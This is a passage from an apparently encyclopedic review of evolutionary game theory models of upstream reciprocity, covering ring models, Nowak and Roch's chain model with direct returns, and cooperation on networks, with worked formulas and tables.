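The condition also assumes that every other player follows the rule strictly. Suppose Cara always helps Dan, whatever happens to her. Ben still refuses her after Ann's defection, but the refusals stop there. Dan, Eve and Ann go on receiving help for as long as the game lasts, so Ann does better by defecting, whatever the value of w. One unconditional helper anywhere in the ring protects a defector. Selection doesn't remove such helpers before a defector appears, because in a ring without defectors they earn as much as everyone else.

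### When willing helpers slip

Masuda points out that w can also be read as the probability that a player who means to help manages to do so, in a game that may go on for ever. She might fail through carelessness or because she is short of money that day. Ann's favour comes back only if N − 1 other people in a row pass it on. The chance of that is again w^(N−1), so the condition is the same.

If willing helpers mistakenly fail to help one time in twenty, w is 0.95 and the ring can have up to 22 members at c/b = 1/3. If the game also has a one-in-twenty chance of ending after each round, w falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the limit falls to 11.

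Slips do lasting damage under this rule even if nobody is a defector. A ring of five has five favours in circulation, and each moves one place per round. A slip removes one for good, because players start favours only in the first round. If players slip one time in twenty, half the help has gone by the fifteenth round on average. The generous helpers in Nowak and Roch's model, by contrast, start a new chain at every turn and so keep replacing the ones that break.

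### Watching the next player

In downstream tit-for-tat, each player's choice depends instead on what the next player in the ring did. A player helps in the first round, and after that helps the next player only if that player helped the one after them in the previous round. After the first round, Eve, who stands just before Ann in the ring, helps Ann only if Ann helped Ben in the round before.

If Ann defects, Eve helps her in round one, sees her refuse Ben, and refuses her in round two. Since Ann never helps, Eve never helps her again. Ann receives b once, and it makes no difference whether the ring has five members or five hundred. Cooperating is better for her if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

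w > c/b.

The condition no longer depends on the size of the ring and is the same as for two players. In the ring of five, Ann now gets 3 points from defecting instead of 12. An unconditional helper also does less harm, because only Eve can protect Ann.

But the other players still suffer. Dan sees Eve refuse Ann, so he refuses Eve in round three. Cara then refuses Dan, and Ben refuses Cara in round five. By then Ben has helped four times and received nothing, so he ends with −4. The ring collapses as completely as before, but the refusals spread in the opposite direction.

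Eve also has little reason to punish Ann. If she keeps helping, Dan keeps helping her, and she earns b − c in every round. If she refuses, she receives b once more and then nothing. Whenever w exceeds c/b, she does better by putting up with the defector. Sigmund describes the same difficulty for reputation in general, where a player who turns away a bad recipient looks bad to observers who notice only the refusal. The rule can still be a Nash equilibrium, because nobody has to punish while everyone cooperates, but the threat is less convincing than the short formula makes it seem.

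Nowak and Sigmund report that Boyd and Richerson thought their model unlikely to lead to cooperation, because the loops must be fairly small, closed and long-lasting. Nowak and Sigmund attribute this to the absence of image scores, which are public records of how much each player has helped. The downstream calculation supports their explanation of the size limit, because Eve needs to know only one other player's last move for a long ring to be as stable as a short one. But the ring still has to last, and someone has to be able to observe that move.

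### Starting among defectors

Cooperation around a ring may never become established, even if it could resist defectors once it was. Richerson and Boyd had found this problem in a 1988 model in which all members of a group play together and each cooperates if enough of the others did in the last round. In a group of ten, a player who cooperates only if five others do will almost never find five like-minded players while the type is rare. Arranging the group in a ring, they say, "helps, but not much". Chiang and Takahashi (2011), in *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, likewise describe the 1989 result as showing that upstream tit-for-tat can emerge only in small groups.

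The ring model is simple enough to show where the trouble lies. Suppose a large population forms rings of N at random, with a share x playing upstream tit-for-tat and the rest defecting. For the first N − 1 rounds, a helper and a defector standing in the same place receive the same help, because a defector's own refusal has not come back yet. The helper gets something extra only from round N on, and only in rings without a single defector. Upstream tit-for-tat spreads if

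(b − c)(wx)^(N−1)/(1 − w) > c[1 − (wx)^(N−1)]/(1 − wx).

The left side is what a helper gains in those later rounds, and the right side is what she gives up by helping before them. When x is 1, this becomes the stability condition again. When x is close to 0, the left side is nearly 0, so rare helpers always lose if rings form at random.

Rare helpers can spread only if they tend to be grouped together. The assortment σ is the probability that any other place in a rare helper's loop is filled by a player of her own type. The next table gives the requirements of both rules for b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9.

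| Players in the ring | Upstream: share needed in random rings | Upstream: σ needed when rare | Downstream: share needed in random rings | Downstream: σ needed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.05 | 6% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.18 | 20% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.31 | 33% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.33 | 37% | 0.19 |
| 20 | never enough | 0.33 | 37% | 0.19 |

A little sorting helps a lot in pairs, because a helper needs only one good partner. In a ring of ten with σ = 0.1, the chance that a rare helper's nine companions are all of her own type is one in a billion. Her benefit therefore has to come from the help she receives before the refusals reach her.

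As the ring grows, the sorting that rare upstream helpers need levels off at σ = c/b, or one third. In a long ring almost no favour gets all the way round. For every act of help a rare helper gives, she receives σ acts from the players before her, so she gains if σb exceeds c. Unconditional helpers would also gain with that much sorting, so in a ring of ten or more, upstream reciprocity adds almost nothing to the effect of sorting. The downstream rule, however, reduces the sorting that rare helpers need from 0.33 to 0.19 even in long rings.

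### How far a ring resembles random helping

The ring and the randomly mixed population differ most in what happens to a favour after Ann gives it. In a ring whose members never make mistakes, every favour comes back to her if the game lasts long enough, while in a large random population hardly any do. Likewise, if Ann refuses to help someone, in the ring she eventually loses all the help she receives, while in the random population she loses almost none.

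The closed loop that makes defection hurt the defector also makes cooperation much more fragile. Chiang and Takahashi note that a chain of reciprocity can't continue if it contains a defector, and in a ring help has no other route. A single defector among 100 players ends all help within 99 rounds. In a randomly mixed population of the same size, she would end some chains, but many others would never reach her.

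As the ring grows, a refusal takes longer to return to the defector. In an infinite ring it never returns, and she keeps all her gains, as she does in the infinite mixed population of Dubey and Chakraborty. The two models give similar results for very large populations but differ for small ones because the ring fixes in advance who helps whom. The ring is therefore a reasonable model of a rota or a circle of neighbours, but a poor one of people who hold doors open for strangers. Masuda later extended the condition to networks of any shape, where a favour can take more than one route.

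Rings exist outside theory, but they are rarely purely upstream. Levati (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity in cyclical networks*, tested rings of three and six people in the laboratory. Masuda mentions the Kula, a ceremonial exchange among islands off eastern New Guinea that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described in 1922. Shell necklaces travel around the islands one way and shell armbands the other, so each trader also gets something back from the partner he gave to.

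## When some help goes straight back to the helper

Nowak and Roch add direct returns, like those in the Kula, to their chain model. A player who receives help repays the giver with probability r. If she doesn't repay, she helps a random third person with probability p. If she does neither, the chain ends. A repayment counts as help, so the person who receives it faces the same two decisions.

Suppose Ann helps Ben, Ben helps her back, Ann then helps Cara, and Cara helps no one. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann ends with 1 point, Ben with 2 and Cara with 3. Ann gains from a chain she started, which almost never happens in a large population where nobody helps their helper back.

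### What a player sets off

A chain now stops only when a recipient neither repays nor passes help on, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − p). Cooperativity therefore becomes

s = q/[(1 − r)(1 − p)].

Generous helpers with q = 1 and p = 0.8 each set off 5 acts of help per time step when nobody repays, and 10 when r = 0.5.

The chain is a series of exchanges in which two people help each other back and forth until one fails to repay, after 1/(1 − r) acts on average. With probability p, that person helps someone new instead, which starts the next exchange. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the average chain has five exchanges of two acts each. A higher r makes each exchange longer but doesn't carry help to more people, because the number of exchanges depends only on p.

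### When one more act pays

If everyone repays with probability r, each act costs Ann c and brings back b with probability r. On average she gains br − c, which is positive if

r > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. At r = 0.5, Ann gives up 1 point each time she helps and gets back 1.5 on average. This is true whether she starts a chain, repays someone or passes help on, because in each case the person she has just helped may repay her. A repayment also gives her another occasion to help, which benefits her on average for the same reason.

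Players in this model never "repay" somebody who did nothing for them, so r is the extra help that a favour brings. In models where players also help after a refusal, only the difference between the two rates of helping matters. Under the condition that Pal and colleagues derive for direct reciprocity, the chance that two players meet again, multiplied by how much likelier the partner is to help after a favour than after a refusal, must exceed c/b. Suppose Ann and Ben meet again with probability 0.8, and Ben helps 90 per cent of the time after a favour and 30 per cent after a refusal. The product is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.48, which exceeds c/b. If Ben helps after 60 per cent of refusals instead, the product is only 0.24, and Ann does better by refusing him.

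### Nowak and Roch's payoff

To compare Ann with a defector, it helps to follow a single exchange. If Ann opens it, she pays c, gets b back with probability r, may then answer with probability r, and so on. Her average gain is

−c + rb − r²c + r³b − … = (br − c)/(1 − r²).

If somebody else opens the exchange, Ann receives b, just as a defector would. But she then answers with probability r, which puts her in the opener's position and adds r(br − c)/(1 − r²). Among players of her own kind, others open as many exchanges with Ann as she opens with them. So for every exchange she opens, her advantage over a defector is the sum of the two amounts:

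u = (br − c)/(1 − r).

In Nowak and Roch's simplified payoff, a player of type i among players of type j scores s_i·u_j, where s_i, the player's cooperativity, is how much help the player sets off and u_j is how well the partners respond. Ann's own habits affect her score only through s, so she gains by setting off more help if her partners' u is positive and less if it is negative.

The score differs from a player's total points because it leaves out the favours that strangers do for everyone alike and uses a different scale. But when two types compete in a large, well-mixed population, it always shows which of them earns more.

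### How many reciprocators it takes

Defectors have s = 0, so they score zero whoever their partners are. As partners they never repay, so their u is −c. If a share x of the population are reciprocators who all have the same p, q and r, and the rest are defectors, reciprocators earn more when xu is larger than (1 − x)c. That gives the invasion barrier, the share that reciprocators must exceed before they can spread:

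x > [c/(b − c)] · [(1 − r)/r].

For b = 3 and c = 1:

| Return probability r | Partners' response u | Share of reciprocators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 17 | 5.6% |

At r = 1/3 the barrier reaches 100 per cent, and at lower values of r no share of reciprocators is enough. A larger benefit b lowers the barrier, whereas it made no difference to the gap in the chain without repayment. With b = 30 and r = 0.5, reciprocators need to be only 3.4 per cent of the population. But the barrier stays above zero while r is below 1, so a lone reciprocator among defectors still loses.

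Ordinary tit-for-tat has the same barrier if r stands for the chance of another round. If that chance is one-half, tit-for-tat players must also make up half the population to overcome the barrier.

Neither p nor q appears in the formula, because they determine how many exchanges a reciprocator opens, which changes the size of her gain or loss but not its sign. The next table shows the reciprocators' lead over defectors, in points, when r is 0.5 and reciprocators start a chain at every turn.

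| Share of reciprocators | Lead if they never pass help on (p = 0) | Lead if they often do (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | −0.87 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.86 |
| 100% (a lone defector) | 1 | 5 |

Once most people cooperate, passing help on makes cooperation more rewarding and more secure. In the right-hand column, each member of a population of reciprocators earns 20 points, while a lone defector gets 15. The corresponding figures in the left-hand column are 4 and 3. But passing help on doesn't get cooperation started, and below the barrier it makes reciprocators lose slightly faster.

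### When two kinds of helper compete

The same score applies to any two types. The more cooperative type is the one with the higher s. The outcome depends on which of the two repays often enough, with r above c/b.

| Who repays often enough | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both types | The more cooperative type takes over |
| Neither type | The less cooperative type takes over |
| Only the more cooperative type | Either can win, depending on their starting shares |
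| Only the less cooperative type | The two types coexist |

Reciprocators facing defectors are an example of the third row, provided their r is above c/b. Coexistence is more surprising. Suppose all players start at every turn. Some, the passers, pass help on with probability 0.8 and repay one favour in five. The others, the repayers, repay half the favours they receive and never pass any on. With b = 3 and c = 1, the passers have s = 6.25 and u = −0.5, and the repayers have s = 2 and u = 1. Passers give more, so they do better when repayers are common and giving is profitable. When passers are common, most favours go unreturned and the repayers do better because they give less. The two types balance when passers make up two thirds of the population.

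But a few defectors can upset this balance, because each would earn 8.1 points per time step, while helpers of either kind would earn 7.6. The simplified score would show a tie because it is reliable for two types but not for three.

### Small steps up or down

Real habits may change gradually instead of jumping from defection to generosity. Adaptive dynamics models this kind of gradual change. It assumes that nearly everyone has the same p, q and r, and that a mutant occasionally appears with slightly different values. If the mutant earns more, its strategy replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

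The mutant's partners are almost all residents, so the sign of the residents' u determines whether selection favours more or less cooperative mutants. Cooperativity increases with p, q and r. If the residents' r is above c/b, selection therefore favours mutants who start more chains, pass on more help or return help to their helpers more often, and all three probabilities rise. If r is below c/b, all three fall. The fall in r makes helping even less worthwhile, because each generation of partners returns less help than the last.

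The three probabilities change at different speeds. If q and p are both 0.2 and r is 0.5, selection acts four times as strongly on starting help (q) as on passing it on (p), assuming mutations of equal size. This is because a small increase in q raises the total help by a larger proportion than the same increase in p.

Random drift offers one possible way out of complete defection. If q is zero, nobody receives help, so selection doesn't act on willingness to repay it, and r might drift above c/b. The first person to do an unprompted favour would then benefit from it, and cooperation could grow. But if people occasionally start chains while r is still low, those who repay do worse, and selection pushes r back down.

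### Does upstream reciprocity hitch-hike?

Nowak and Roch conclude that upstream reciprocity can "hitch-hike" on direct reciprocity, and Dubey and Chakraborty still list direct reciprocity among the factors that help it emerge. The calculation supports this if people already repay favours. In a population where everyone starts a chain at every turn and repays half the favours they receive, but nobody passes help on, each player earns 4 points. A newcomer who does the same but also passes help on with probability 0.8 earns 4.7. Her type spreads from any starting share, and once it has taken over, everyone earns 20.

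The newcomer makes her extra profit from the strangers she helps, because half of them repay her. Passing help on is in effect an opening move in a new round of direct reciprocity. In the model, being helped has no special value as a prompt for that move. She would gain as much by helping someone unprompted, or by helping someone whenever it rained. This is why q rises along with p.

In Nowak and Roch's model, passing help on brings a net gain when r is above c/b, and when r is below c/b, both passing help on and repaying bring a net loss. Upstream reciprocity depends on other people's readiness to repay, but the gains from repaying never have to make up for losses from passing help on. People sometimes describe paying it forward as misdirected gratitude, a by-product of a feeling that evolved for repaying. That description doesn't quite fit the model, because a by-product in this sense would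 be a loss that people put up with because repaying is so useful.

This follows from assuming that a stranger is as likely to return a favour as someone with whom Ann has already traded favours. Suppose instead that strangers return only one favour in ten, while people already in an exchange return four in five. On average, Ann then gains 3.9 points over the rest of the exchange by returning a favour and loses 0.4 by helping a stranger. Passing help on would then really be a misfire, and it could last only if people were unable to return favours without also helping strangers.

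Repaying help and passing it on may not be so closely linked. *What is gratitude research missing?*, a review of psychological work, describes how researchers came to distinguish gratitude, a pleasant response to someone's goodwill, from indebtedness, which has more to do with pressure to repay. If people repay help mainly out of indebtedness and pass it on mainly out of gratitude, selection could strengthen one behavior and weaken the other.

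The hitch-hiking result also assumes that taking part in all these exchanges is free, and Peña and colleagues argue that the result depends on the cost of taking part.

### As repayment becomes certain

Above the threshold, selection keeps raising r along with p and q, which eventually leaves no role for upstream reciprocity. The share of helping acts that go to someone new is 1 − r, so at r = 0.99 it is only one in a hundred. At r = 1, the first two people to help each other would continue forever, and neither would ever get to decide whether to help a third. The formulas for s and u also stop working at r = 1, because both become infinite.

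Nowak and Roch therefore assume that r has an upper limit below 1. That seems reasonable, because the giver may have left town or need nothing that Ben can offer, or Ben may never find out who helped him. If the limit is 0.5 and c/b is one third, r can rise to its limit while p and q go on rising, and people keep passing help on. If the limit is below one third, all three decline.

So upstream reciprocity needs people who can repay fairly often but not always. The best-known examples of paying it forward don't fit this well. At a drive-through, the customer who paid has usually gone before the next one hears about it, so r is close to zero. Franklin ruled out repayment from the start. Direct return might explain the general habit of passing favours on, if people acquired it among neighbours and colleagues who often repay, but it doesn't make the habit profitable in these cases.

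### Passing on instead of paying back

Pal and colleagues found the opposite of hitch-hiking. In one set of simulations, players could respond either to how their current partner had treated them before or to how their last partner, whoever that was, had treated them. Everyone defected at the start, and mutants appeared rarely. The more often pairs met, the more players cooperated and the less they used upstream reciprocity, so direct reciprocity was sustaining the cooperation.

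They attribute the disagreement to how the two models treat direct reciprocity. In their model, players choose which of two kinds of experience to base a decision on. In Nowak and Roch's model, a direct return only follows a favour, so it works more like a reward. Players there decide whether to return a favour first and pass help on only if they decide not to, so a higher p never prevents a direct return.

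If passing on does replace some repayments, Nowak and Roch's formulas imply that chance alone can leave cooperation open to defectors. Suppose two types both start at every turn, one with r = 0.5 and p = 0.6 and the other with r = 0.2 and p = 0.75. Each has a 0.2 chance of neither repaying nor passing on, so both have s = 5 and earn the same in any mixture of the two. The second type can therefore become common by luck. Once it exceeds five ninths of the population, the average chance of repayment falls below one third, and with b = 3 and c = 1 defectors start to earn more than either type.

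Pal and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a simulation that also allowed players to use reputation. Cooperative players who relied on upstream reciprocity drifted in among direct reciprocators without any advantage over them, and defectors then invaded. Selection didn't stop the drift because when a player passes a favour on instead of repaying it, the loss falls on the person who helped her rather than on her.

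In Nowak and Roch's model, this drift can happen only if p can rise as r falls. If both were at their upper limits, a player who repaid less would give less help overall, and selection would work against her as long as most others still repaid often enough. Hitch-hiking is therefore safest where people repay whenever they can and pass help on only when they can't.

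## When players help only their neighbours

On a network, Ann can help only the people she has ties to. This can benefit her in two ways. The first is network reciprocity, in which helpers end up next to other helpers when people copy their neighbours or children settle near their parents. This favours helpers of every kind, including those who never pass anything on. Second, if Ann and the people around her have only three or four ties each, a favour she does for Ben is passed on among people nearby for a few steps and may well come back to her. Most network models contain both effects, so it takes some care to tell which one sustains cooperation.

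### Two blocks on a line

Nowak and Roch put players on an endless line, with helpers on one side and defectors on the other. Each act of help goes to the left or right neighbour with equal probability. Players can copy only their neighbours, so strategies change only at the border between the two groups, and the direction the border moves determines which strategy spreads. The table shows what players receive and earn per time step when b = 3 and c = 1.

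| Position | Spontaneous helpers: acts received | Points earned | Generous helpers (p = 0.8): acts received | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper far from the border | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Second-last helper | 1 | 2 | 3.44 | 6.56 |
| Last helper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.88 | 3.13 |
| First defector | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Second defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the helpers are spontaneous helpers, the last helper and the first defector receive the same amount of help. If they are generous, the last helper receives 1.5 times as much as the defector. The defector gets help only from the last helper, who has one helping neighbour and so has little to pass on. The last helper gets help from the second-last one, who has helpers on both sides. So a defector loses something by stopping chains on a line, but not in a large mixed population.

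The block of helpers can grow even though the first defector still earns more than the last helper. This can happen when players occasionally choose again between their own strategy and those of their two neighbours, and higher earnings make a strategy only slightly more likely to be chosen (weak selection). The last helper then compares himself and a helper who earns a lot with one defector, while the first defector compares herself and a defector who earns nothing with one helper. The block tends to grow if three times the last helper's earnings plus the second-last helper's exceed three times the first defector's plus the second defector's. These sums are 15.9 and 11.3 for generous helpers, whose block grows, and 3.5 and 4.5 for spontaneous helpers, whose block shrinks.

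In general, spontaneous helpers need b/c to be above 4. Generous helpers need it to be above

h(p) = [8 + 2p + 8√(1 − p²)] / [3 + 4p + √(1 − p²)].

This is 4 at p = 0, 2.72 at p = 0.5 and 2.12 at p = 0.8, and it approaches 10/7 (about 1.43) as p approaches 1. Generous helpers also need b/c above h(p) to displace spontaneous helpers. To displace passers-on at p = 0.8, they need b/c above only 1.54, because passers-on keep most chains going.

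The exact numbers depend on how players replace one another. In the ring of helpers and defectors described earlier, b/c only had to exceed 2, because a dead player's own strategy was excluded from the competition for the empty place. The formula for h(p) also doesn't explain how a block of helpers first forms. With b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.8, a pair of generous helpers among defectors tends to shrink, a block of three is as likely to grow as to shrink, and a block of four tends to grow. The first few helpers therefore need luck to spread, though not much under weak selection.

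### How generous helpers take the hubs

Few people live on a line. Iwagami and Masuda simulated 10,000 players on five different networks. On the cycle, each player has one neighbour on each side. The other four networks have eight neighbours per player on average:

- On the extended cycle, players have ties to the four nearest players on each side.
- On the square lattice, they have ties to the eight squares around them.
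- On the regular random graph, everyone has ties to eight players picked at random.
- On the scale-free network, most players have few ties and a few "hubs" have a great many.

In the main simulations, half the players started as generous helpers with p = 0.8 and half as defectors. After each round of chains, 200 randomly chosen players each copied their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than they had.

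With c set to 1, the final population on four of the networks jumped from all defectors to all generous helpers once b passed a threshold. The scale-free network had the lowest threshold, followed by the cycle, the extended cycle and the square lattice. On the cycle, generous helpers survived when b was above about 2.6. The formula gives 2.12, which is fairly close considering that selection was strong, because these players always copied the best neighbour. On the regular random graph, generous helpers failed even at b = 10, the highest value simulated.

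The scale-free network supports cooperation well because a random walk visits players roughly in proportion to how many ties they have. Hubs receive far more help than anyone else, whatever their strategy, so their neighbours tend to copy them. A defector on a hub earns a lot at first, but once her neighbours copy her, they stop passing help on to her. Soon a generous neighbour earns more than she does, and she switches to generosity. When the neighbours of a generous hub copy it, more chains reach the hub and it becomes richer still. Defectors at the edge of the network can exploit the hub, but they have few ties and never become as rich. In a run with b at only 1.5, generous helpers held most of the hubs after 200 rounds and later took over the whole network.

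Throughout that run, the average defector earned more than the average generous helper. In a well-mixed population the defectors would have won. Here they died out because players copy their neighbours rather than the average member of the other type, and a neighbour is much more likely than a random player to be a hub.

The main result held when Iwagami and Masuda changed p, the number of neighbours and the number of players who reconsidered in each round. Generous helpers did better with an average of six neighbours than with fourteen. The scale-free network's advantage over the cycle was less robust, since the cycle needed a similar or smaller benefit when copying was partly random.

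### Would Ann gain by stopping?

A year later, Masuda came to nearly the opposite conclusion about scale-free networks. He extended Boyd and Richerson's ring model to networks of any shape and tested whether upstream tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium, so the players in his model don't copy each other's strategies.

On a network a favour wanders, and it can take any number of steps to come back. Players in Masuda's model divide the help they pass on equally among their neighbours, which on average is the same as passing each favour to a random neighbour. If a favour first returns to Ann after T steps, the chance that the game has lasted long enough is w^(T−1). Let R be the average of w^(T−1) over all the routes the favour might take. R is then simply the chance that the favour comes back in time, and Masuda's condition amounts to

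R > c/b.

The condition must hold for every player in the network. On a ring, T always equals N, which gives Boyd and Richerson's condition again. The same condition applies to Nowak and Roch's generous helpers if p replaces w.

On an endless line, a favour can return to the player who started it only if players can help the neighbour on either side. In that case, R is 0.5 when w is 0.8, so helping brings a net benefit whenever b/c is above 2.

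Social networks are full of triangles, in which two of Ann's friends are also friends with each other, and sociologists had hoped that these short loops would support upstream reciprocity. Masuda compared networks with many and with few triangles and found that they help only a little. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose players stand in a circle and each has ties to the three nearest people on either side. This network has many triangles, since six in ten pairs of Ann's neighbours know each other. When Ann helps Ben, he helps her straight back with probability 1/6. The favour returns through a triangle if Ben helps a friend they share and that friend then chooses Ann from among six neighbours, which has a probability of only 1/12. With b = 3, the direct return is worth 0.5 points to Ann on average and the triangles add 0.25, so even if the game is certain to continue, she gets back 0.75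 points for help that cost her 1.

Cooperation was also harder to sustain in larger networks. With c/b at one third and about six neighbours each, the required w approached 1 as the population grew, except on a circle without long-distance ties. But this depends on the size of the benefit. In a very large random network where everyone has d neighbours and nobody drops a favour, the chance that a favour ever returns to the player who started it is 1/(d − 1). With six neighbours that is one in five, which is too low when b/c is 3. If b/c were above 5, helping could leave the helper better off in a network of any size, provided w was high enough.

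Scale-free networks did worse than networks in which everyone has a similar number of ties, because players with few ties are the first to be tempted to defect. In a network of 200 people who have six ties on average, a favour takes an average of 400 steps to return to someone with three ties and 200 steps to return to someone with six. A poorly connected player's refusal also stops little help from being passed on, so it does little damage that could come back to her. In all the networks Masuda studied, her defection then tempted others, until everyone had defected.

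### Rich neighbours and good advice

The same kind of network comes out best in one analysis and worst in the other because Ann decides what to do differently in each. In the simulations she copies a rich neighbour, while in Masuda's analysis she considers what she herself would earn if she changed her behaviour.

Hubs are rich mainly because they have many ties, and Ann doesn't acquire those ties by copying a hub's strategy. In the run with b = 1.5, generous helping won even though it was not a Nash equilibrium. For a player to gain by helping there, a favour would have to come back two times in three. Every player on that network has at least four neighbours, so at each step the favour is lost with probability 0.2 and goes to Ann with probability at most 0.2 (0.8 × 1/4). It therefore comes back at most half the time, and every player in the winning population would have earned more by defecting.

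Generous helpers can also die out where a lone defector among them would be better off helping. This happened in simulations on a large regular random graph with eight neighbours, p = 0.8 and b = 10. If everyone is generous, a favour comes back with probability 0.108, which is just enough to meet this condition. The helpers died out because half their neighbours were defectors at the start, and most favours ended with a defector before they could return.

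Which test is better depends on how behaviour spreads. If a prosperous animal has more young and they settle nearby, its behaviour spreads whether it prospered through generosity or through a good position, so copying the rich is a fair description. Copying the rich is a less convincing description of people, who can often see that a popular neighbour gets more help because she knows more people. Iwagami and Masuda call this a major limitation of their study. They expect the advantage of scale-free networks to shrink if players compare earnings per tie, as it does in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

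### Networks where everyone already follows the rule

In *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation* (2017), Utkovski, Stojkoski and colleagues assume that everyone already practises a kind of upstream reciprocity and work out how much help results. In each round, every player asks a random neighbour for help. The more points the neighbour has accumulated, the more likely it is to agree, regardless of who is asking.

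The result depends on how often each player is asked for help. A player's average number of requests per round is the sum of 1/d over all her neighbours, where d is the number of ties each neighbour has. Everyone ends up helping every time if b/c is at least as large as the highest average in the network. If all players have the same number of ties, each gets one request per round on average, and any b above c is enough. On a scale-free network, a hub with 100 neighbours who have five ties each gets an average of 20 requests per round but makes only one, so it agrees to them all only if b/c is at least 20. In *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas*, Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to other games, including the snowdrift game, and again found that cooperation emerges and that a player's position in the network determines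 how much she helps.

These results don't show that cooperation can withstand defectors, and Utkovski and colleagues say that strategies do not compete in their model. Suppose everyone has eight neighbours, b is 3 and c is 1, and Ann stops helping. Each of her neighbours still gets help seven times in eight and earns 1.63 points per round. Because they are still gaining, they keep helping everyone indefinitely, including Ann, who now earns 3 points per round instead of 2.

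Utkovski and colleagues added permanent defectors in some simulations, and scale-free networks were the most robust to them. But they counted a network as failed only when no player still helped every time. Scale-free networks easily avoid failure by this measure because many of their players are rarely asked for help.

### Scattering the young

Van Doorn and Taborsky (2011) separated the two effects of a network in *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks*. In their model, parents who earn more have more offspring, but each newborn gets a random place in the network. Helpers therefore never build up clusters of their own kind, and the network can favour them only by returning chains of help to them.

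The helpers in this model start chains and always pass help on, so a chain ends only when it reaches a defector. Suppose Ann starts a chain that comes back to her k times before it ends. She has helped k + 1 times and received help k times, so she gains kb − (k + 1)c. A defector in her place would have started nothing and gained nothing. If someone else starts the chain and it reaches Ann, she receives help k + 1 times and gives it k + 1 times. A defector would have taken b once and ended the chain. Ann's advantage is again kb − (k + 1)c. So selection favours helpers if

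c < b · k/(k + 1),

where k is now the average number of returns. If a favour has the same chance R of coming back each time, k/(k + 1) is equal to R. The condition is therefore the same as Masuda's, except that defectors end the chains here instead of the game running out.

When there is only one helper, k is zero, because her neighbours never pass help on. Because k rises with the share of helpers, helpers spread above a critical share and decline below it. Van Doorn and Taborsky calculated this critical share for a real network of 62 bottlenose dolphins, in which each animal has about five regular companions.

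| b/c | Average number of returns needed | Share of helpers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 71% |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 92% |

These barriers are too high for selection to carry a few helpers over them, but in a population this small, chance sometimes can. When b/c was 5 and both b and c were small compared with an animal's total fitness, the simulated dolphins switched from all defectors to all helpers about once in 11,000 generations and back about once in 37,000. In the long run, three quarters of them were helpers. Switches to helping are more common because helpers lose little when they are rare, as their chains stop almost at once, while defectors lose a lot when helpers are common and long chains would have come back to them.

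Helpers need few neighbours each to become established. While they are rare, the chance that their help returns to them is roughly their share of the population divided by the average number of neighbours. Dividing the network into communities helps little then, because a longer loop needs at least two other helpers in the right places. Once helpers are common, communities protect them well. A chain of help tends to stay in the community where it began, so a defector mostly uses up the goodwill of her own neighbours and can't reach helpers elsewhere. Long-distance ties weaken this protection, so van Doorn and Taborsky expect scale-free networks, where hubs connect everything, to be bad for upstream reciprocity unless offspring settle close to their parents. They agree with Masuda on this point because neither model lets success spread from a hub to its neighbours.

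Van Doorn and Taborsky also examined 19 networks of wild vertebrates, from guppies to baboons. In almost all of them, a random walk took longer to reach a given individual than it would in a random network with the same number of ties. These longer walks should make established cooperation harder to invade. One exception was a colony of bats with two clear communities. The single bat that linked them had more ties than any other, so chains of help could easily pass from one community to the other.

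Their model favours chains in one respect, because its helpers always pass a favour on. In a well-mixed population of a million with a single defector, Ann's favour keeps moving until it reaches either her or the defector, and the two are equally likely. So it comes back half the time, and helping is worthwhile if b/c is above 2, although Ann may wait hundreds of thousands of steps. With p = 0.8, the chain would almost certainly have ended long before then. On a large random network with five neighbours each and p = 0.8, R is only 0.18 even if everyone is a helper, so helping is worthwhile only if b/c is above 5.5. Communities should also give less protection when chains are this short.

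### Direct reciprocity in disguise?

After Ann helps Ben, he passes the favour to a random neighbour, who may be Ann herself. If he has d neighbours, he helps her straight back with probability 1/d, without intending to return the favour or remembering that she helped him. Van Doorn and Taborsky acknowledge that when helpers are rare, nearly all the help they get back comes from this accident.

When everyone helps, most favours that return still come directly from the person who was helped, as long as chains are fairly short. With p = 0.8, a favour on a line returns to Ann with probability 0.5, and the probability that it comes straight from the person she helped is 0.4. On a large random network with eight neighbours, the figures are 0.108 and 0.1. So between 80 and 92 per cent of the favours that return do so at the first opportunity. If players never helped the person who had just helped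 them, a chain on a line would keep moving in one direction and never come back.

This explains why sparse networks do so well. When direct return was a deliberate act, helping was worthwhile if the return probability r was above c/b. On a network r is about p/d, so b/c must be above d/p, or slightly less if longer loops contribute. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile for Ann only if she has at most two neighbours. Masuda expects one-way networks to be worse for cooperation than the two-way ones he studied, because they allow less direct return. In *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, Leimar and Bshary (2024) modelled animals that help one another through lasting bonds between pairs, and also found that helping is stable only if social neighbourhoods are fairly small.

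But "direct reciprocity in disguise" doesn't cover every case. When nearly everyone helps and few favours get lost, much of the return can come by longer routes, as it does in van Doorn and Taborsky's communities. Generous hubs succeeded at b = 1.5 mainly because of copying. Returns of any kind contributed little, since Ann's favours could not have come back often enough to make up for what she gave. Accidental repayment is also easier than deliberate repayment, so an animal with a poor memory and few companions could get some of the benefits of direct reciprocity by being helpful after a good experience.

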